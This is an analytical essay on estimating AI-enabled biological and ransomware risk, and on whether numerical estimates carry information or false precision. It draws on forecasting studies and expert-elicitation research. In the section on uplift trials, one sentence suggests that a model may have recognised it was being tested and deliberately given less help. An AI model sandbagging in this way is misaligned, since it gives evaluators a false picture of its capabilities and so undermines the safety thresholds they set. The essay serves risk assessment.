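Anterola and colleagues tried to apply SaferAI's six steps to biological risk but stopped before producing a numerical estimate. For cybercrime, they had started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who put worldwide damage at around $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is wide, but it is based on victim surveys and security spending figures. For biological attacks of this kind, nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm.

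The model has a structure but few numerical values. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies together the probabilities of success at each stage. It uses OR gates for stages that attackers can complete by any one of several routes.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Scores on biology tests | Data, such as about 52% for the best AI model on the Virology Capabilities Test and 22% for experts |
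| Results of companies' trials | Data from small samples |
| Chance of success at each stage | Left for specialists to estimate |
| Number of attacks and deaths per attack | Left blank |
| The increase that should trigger safeguards | A placeholder, "for example" a doubling |

The placeholder comes from Anthropic, which has run its own trials of how much its models help people write plans for biological work. Anterola and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and that the ratio rose to 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set beforehand as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The figures came without confidence intervals, so the differences between the models may be chance. A model may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

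A plan's score can double without any change in risk, because plans that score 30% and 60% are both certain to fail if each contains a fatal mistake. If AI did double laboratory success for everyone in Righetti's formula, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.30%, or one extra epidemic in about 670 years, with a median of 2,000 extra deaths a year. A company could set a limit on that risk and work backwards to a multiplier, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for test scores. This would justify the threshold, but the threshold would still be subject to all the uncertainty about how many people would try.

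Anterola and colleagues want safeguards to apply if the multiplier exceeds the threshold at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios and AI gives statistically significant help at the hardest stages, which depend on physical materials and practical skill. If the Hong trial's interval follows the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 90th percentile is about 2.1. The trial would thus meet the first condition at a threshold of two, even though the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, because the trial was too small to rule out a large effect, whereas a larger trial with the same best estimate would not meet it. This condition may be sensible caution, since it gives companies a reason to pay for larger trials. The Hong trial would not trigger the rule, however, because it does not meet the second condition.

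They conclude that no existing test is hard enough for current models, widely accepted, and broad enough to cover a whole attack. SaferAI is working on part of the problem by leading the risk modelling in a consortium, run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that supports the European Union's AI Act.

### How far the estimates agree

| Study | Harm | Who causes it | Annual risk without the AI advance | Assumed AI advance | Annual risk with it |
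|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | One to five people, deliberately | 0.15% | 10 more STEM graduates in 100 can make a virus, and AI helps them plan | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | The same | 0.1% | The same | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Anyone | 0.3% | AI matches the best virologists on a test | 1.5% |
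| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | Anyone, including by accident | 0.3% | Five times as many beginners succeed in a trial | 0.7% |
| Anterola and colleagues | Deaths and injuries | Mainly beginners and expert teams | None given | Help at the hardest stages | None given |

The estimates without the AI advance look close. The different definitions matter less than they seem to, because Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths but assumes that 95% of them would kill over 100,000. His lone attackers would then account for about half of the risk that the surveys found for all human causes combined. That is a large share for people he describes as among the least able to succeed, but the surveys' answers vary so much that they are only weak evidence against his estimate.

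The agreement is also weaker evidence than four separate studies would provide. Righetti used answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey as a source, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters because they had given good answers in that survey. The institute also ran the second survey. If the people it consulted share a mistaken idea of how many people would want to start an epidemic, the mistake could affect every number in the table. SaferAI's consortium could provide a more independent check by asking specialists who haven't seen these figures.

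## Do the numbers carry information or false precision?

The ransomware calculation with AI ended in an annual loss of $118.8 million. Nobody could know the number of gangs or their success rates well enough to justify four digits. Writing "about $100 million" would look more modest, but it would rest on the same guesses. False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports, and people who complain of it usually mean one of four things:

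- The figure is wrong.
- The range around it is too narrow.
- It adds nothing to a word such as "likely".
- Readers trust it too much.

An estimate can fail on one of these and pass on the others. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is right on average, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### How uncertainty grows

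Suppose an analyst multiplies six factors, as Righetti did for biological attacks, and gets a loss of $40 million a year. Specialists are 90% sure that each factor is no more than three times too high or too low. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, meaning they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, each 90% range extends ln 3, or about 1.10, in either direction.

If the errors are independent, some cancel out. The analyst squares the six spreads, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 2.69, or a factor of about 15. If they all move together, nothing cancels and the spreads simply add up to 6.59, a factor of 729:

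$$e^{\sqrt{6}\,\ln 3} = 3^{\sqrt{6}} \approx 15 \qquad\qquad e^{6 \ln 3} = 3^6 = 729$$

| How the six errors are related | Total uncertain by a factor of | 90% range around $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | $2.7 million to $590 million |
| Weakly linked (correlation of 0.2 between each pair) | 45 | $0.9 million to $1.8 billion |
| All move together | 729 | $55,000 to $29 billion |

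The weak link in the middle row triples the uncertainty, and one specialist's general pessimism about AI could easily produce it.

### When a comparison survives

An estimate that is 15 times too high can still show which step of an attack to worry about. In the original ransomware calculation, an AI model that made gaining administrator privileges certain would multiply the loss by 2.5, while one that made encryption certain would multiply it by 1.25. An error in the number of gangs would change both losses by the same factor, so gaining privileges would still be the bigger worry.

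Less of the error cancels when the analyst compares whole attacks. Suppose one attack has ten times the estimated loss of another, and each estimate has six factors with independent errors, as in the first row of the table. If the two attacks have no factors in common, the chance that the first is really worse is about 84%. If they share four of the six, it is about 96%. When the estimates differ only by a factor of two, these chances fall to 62% and 70%, so a safety team shouldn't rely much on the order of two neighbouring attacks on a list.

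The ranking of steps can also be wrong. If gangs already gain privileges 85% of the time rather than 40%, AI has more room to improve encryption than to improve gaining privileges. If they can buy a stolen administrator password, help with gaining privileges may hardly matter. The first error is in the estimate for a single step and the second is in the model's structure, and neither cancels out when the steps are compared.

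### What rounding does to a forecast

Many intelligence analysts doubt that small differences in probability mean anything. In a well-known textbook, Mark Lowenthal asked what separated a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts, made between 2011 and 2015, came from 1,832 people answering 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

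The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its band and scored it again. With three bands, for instance, any forecast above 67% became 83%.

| Scale | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
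|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official intelligence terms (2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three bands, like "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Two bands, likely or unlikely | 31% | 15% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. A few questions also pull up the averages. On the median question, using two bands raised their error by 142%.

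Friedman and colleagues are right that vague language loses information, but the loss can be small. In the first row, using seven terms with agreed meanings reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. A safety framework whose only test is whether AI gives "significant" help is closer to the last row. Defining a few more levels could recover much of the loss without using percentages.

The test is also generous to words, because it assumes that a reader takes each one to mean the middle of its band.

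### What readers make of words

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They advised President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

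Official definitions help only if everyone uses the same ones. "Almost certain" starts at 86% on one American intelligence scale and at 95% on another. A 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the American election included a scale with fourteen terms, but its key judgements used none of them, relying instead on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence". Strictly speaking, those terms describe how good the basis for a judgement is, not how likely it is to be true.

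*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that people have read imprecise climate forecasts as more confident than the scientists intended. Leaving out a number to avoid seeming overconfident may therefore make an analyst seem more confident.

### From elections to catastrophes

The tournament is good evidence that some people can usefully put a probability on a one-off event, because most of its questions concerned events with no exact precedent. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives Greece leaving the eurozone as an example of such an event about which people can report their beliefs as probabilities.

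These forecasting results are much weaker evidence about catastrophes. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, so they soon learned how they had done. Someone who puts the chance of a man-made epidemic at 0.3% a year may never find out whether that was a good estimate.

The Brier score is also a poor guide to accuracy at such low probabilities. A forecaster could do very well in a tournament and still be wrong by a factor of ten on every catastrophe. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%, the mistake adds only 0.00008 to the forecaster's score on average. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Yet if the disaster would cost $100 billion, the first mistake raises the estimate of expected loss from $100 million to $1 billion.

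Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but in the published results this depends on who is forecasting. Rounding superforecasters' estimates in the lowest of seven equal bands raised their average error by 86%. Rounding all forecasters' estimates in that band raised the average error by 3.4%, but the median question's score improved slightly. The band runs from 0 to 14%, so it includes events that happen one time in ten as well as very rare ones.

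Ordinary probability words are too coarse for risks this low. The lowest official intelligence term covers 1% to 5%, while the estimates of biological risk run from 0.1% to 1.5% a year. A government that used only these words could not express the sevenfold rise that Righetti calculated. Describing such risks in words would require several terms for chances below 1%, each with a stated range.

### Experts who are too sure

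*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. About two thirds of the officials did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

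Officials who answered in words such as "likely" and "almost certain" were about as overconfident as those who used numbers, so banning numbers would not have fixed the overconfidence. But these were quick survey answers, and more careful work may be better. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident.

Spending about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence improved officials' average Brier score to 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't do the reading. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than either group. Being less certain about statements like these means moving closer to 50%, but that would be bad advice for somebody who puts the chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.3%. The equivalent for a rare disaster is to give a wider range.

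In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan reports that experts' ranges were too narrow across 21 studies. Suppose a calculation has six factors, and the ranges that specialists call 90% contain the truth only half the time. An accurate 90% range for each factor would then extend by a factor of about 15 instead of three, and the range for the total by a factor of about 700, even if the errors are independent. Running a simulation can't reveal this overconfidence, because the specialists' stated confidence is one of its inputs.

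One remedy is to test the experts. Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. An analyst could ask ransomware specialists to estimate last year's average recovery cost before showing them the survey. Test questions that resemble "how many people would try to start an epidemic?" are much harder to find, and experts who do well on easier questions may be no better than others at answering that one.

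Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. He warns elsewhere that elicitation is no low-cost substitute for research. For AI, this is a reason to fund trials of how much models help people before running another survey about it. Morgan also considers words alone inadequate for describing uncertainty, so his warnings give little support for using expert judgment without numbers.

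### How readers react to a number

In 2007 the American National Intelligence Council said it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested such worries in experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to what the Council feared, decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information.

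The same experiments also found that using numbers made people more overconfident when they had to make the estimates themselves, and the effect was strongest among the worst forecasters. The later surveys of NATO officials found no meaningful difference between words and numbers, so it is unclear how general the effect is. Both results suggest training the people who produce estimates before focusing on readers.

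We can learn less from these experiments about loss estimates with very wide ranges. An executive might read SaferAI's most common result for ransomware against smaller firms, $103 million, and ignore the range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, or might see the range and decide that the estimate is worthless. Fischhoff and Davis (2014), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, warn of both reactions and argue that what an expert should report depends on the decision. A firm dividing its security budget needs to know which step of an attack to defend, and how sure the analyst is of that. A company that has set a limit on harm needs to know the chance that its AI model would exceed it.

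### Rare, enormous losses

Sometimes even an honest range leaves out most of the risk. Suppose that in 199 years out of 200, one kind of malware costs between $8 million and $12 million, with an average of $10 million. In the remaining year it spreads out of control and costs $10 billion. The average over all 200 years is about $60 million a year:

$$0.995 \times \$10\text{ million} + 0.005 \times \$10\text{ billion} \approx \$60\text{ million}$$

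An analyst could truthfully report a best guess of $10 million and a 98% range of $8 million to $12 million, even though outcomes outside that range would account for five sixths of the expected loss.

The average loss of $60 million takes the disaster into account but doesn't show that one is possible, which is Kaplan and Garrick's objection to expected values. For someone preparing for a bad year, the most useful figure is the 0.5% chance of losing more than $1 billion. California's and New York's AI laws define catastrophic risk partly by damage above $1 billion, so the chance of exceeding that amount would fit them better than an average.

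The average is also harder to estimate when losses have a "heavy tail", meaning that extreme losses are rare but not nearly as rare as they would be on a bell curve. A common model of such losses is the power law. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that an attack costs more than $x$ million is

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The mean loss is $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$ million dollars, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls towards 1.

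| $\alpha$ | Mean loss per attack | Chance that an attack costs over $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | $6 million | 0.40% |
| 1.10 | $11 million | 0.63% |
| 1.05 | $21 million | 0.79% |

From the first row to the last, the mean increases by a factor of three and a half, while the chance of a loss above $100 million only doubles. An analyst could not determine which row is right from records of a few dozen attacks. Like the mean, the chances of much larger losses are unreliable, and the chance of a loss above $1 trillion differs eightfold between the rows.

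The same problem arises in the calculation with six factors. If all the errors move together, the median is still $40 million and the top of the 90% range is $29 billion, but the mean is about $123 billion. That mean is not a credible forecast, because it depends on the exact shape of the curve where there are no data. Touzet and colleagues list better methods for tail risk among the priorities for future work on AI. Until those exist, an analyst can report the median, the mean and the chance of exceeding a few stated losses, so that readers can see when these measures give different impressions.

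### Four questions to ask of an estimate

A reader who can't check the inputs can still learn a lot about an estimate by asking:

1. Would the decision change anywhere within the range?
2. Which input drives the uncertainty?
3. What did the analyst leave out?
4. What observation would count against it?

If a company would withhold a model only when ransomware losses at smaller firms exceeded $5 billion a year, nearly all of SaferAI's range for those losses would support the same decision, and paying for a more exact figure would be a waste. If the company's limit were $500 million, part of the range would support withholding the model and part would support releasing it. Friedman and colleagues add that when officials face many similar decisions, a few will be close calls, and small improvements in accuracy will change those. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, so it has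 less to gain from such improvements.

The input with the widest range usually deserves the most attention. Suppose a model multiplies six independent factors, five of them uncertain by a factor of three and the sixth by a factor of 30. The result is uncertain by a factor of about 66. Learning the sixth factor exactly would cut that to 12, while learning any one of the others would cut it only to 57. Refining the other five can therefore make a report more detailed while leaving its uncertainty almost the same.

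It helps to ask which way each omission pushes the estimate. Leaving out new ways to attack makes it too low, and leaving out firms' improved defences makes it too high. The analyst can't assume these errors cancel out, but if every important omission pushes the same way, the estimate is at least useful as an upper or lower limit.

Almost any year's losses could fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion, so the last question needs a narrower prediction. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study estimated that late-2025 AI would raise a gang's chance of getting into a smaller firm from 60% to 66%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, investigators would need records of about 1,000 attempts with AI and 1,000 without. The prediction is testable in principle, but it is hard to test now because investigators rarely have records of failed attempts.

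### The same questions for a story

A story doesn't give a range of values, but a reader can change its details and see whether the decision changes. In the AI version of the kitchen-fittings story, the gang gains administrator privileges in two hours and a contractor notices the alert too late. The outcome depends heavily on when the contractor notices the alert, much as an estimate depends heavily on the input with the widest range. If the contractor's software disconnected suspicious computers automatically, the gang's extra speed might not matter, and the firm might buy that software instead of worrying about AI.

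Omissions from a scenario are harder to see, because a good story feels complete. *What Do We Really Know* (2025), a commentary on Friedman's surveys, points out that historians usually know how their story turned out, and that in the most compelling stories early events set the ending in motion. Someone writing an attack scenario also knows the ending, and can include only the details that lead to it. A reader can correct for this by stopping halfway, when the gang has got into one computer, and listing what else might happen next.

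Observations can also count against a story, but only against its claim that the attack is possible. Testers could build a copy of the firm's network and give an AI model two hours to gain administrator privileges. If the model had good tools and repeated attempts but never succeeded, the author would have to change the story or explain why a real gang would do better. A year without such an attack on any kitchen-fittings firm would not count against the story, because the author never claimed that the attack was common.
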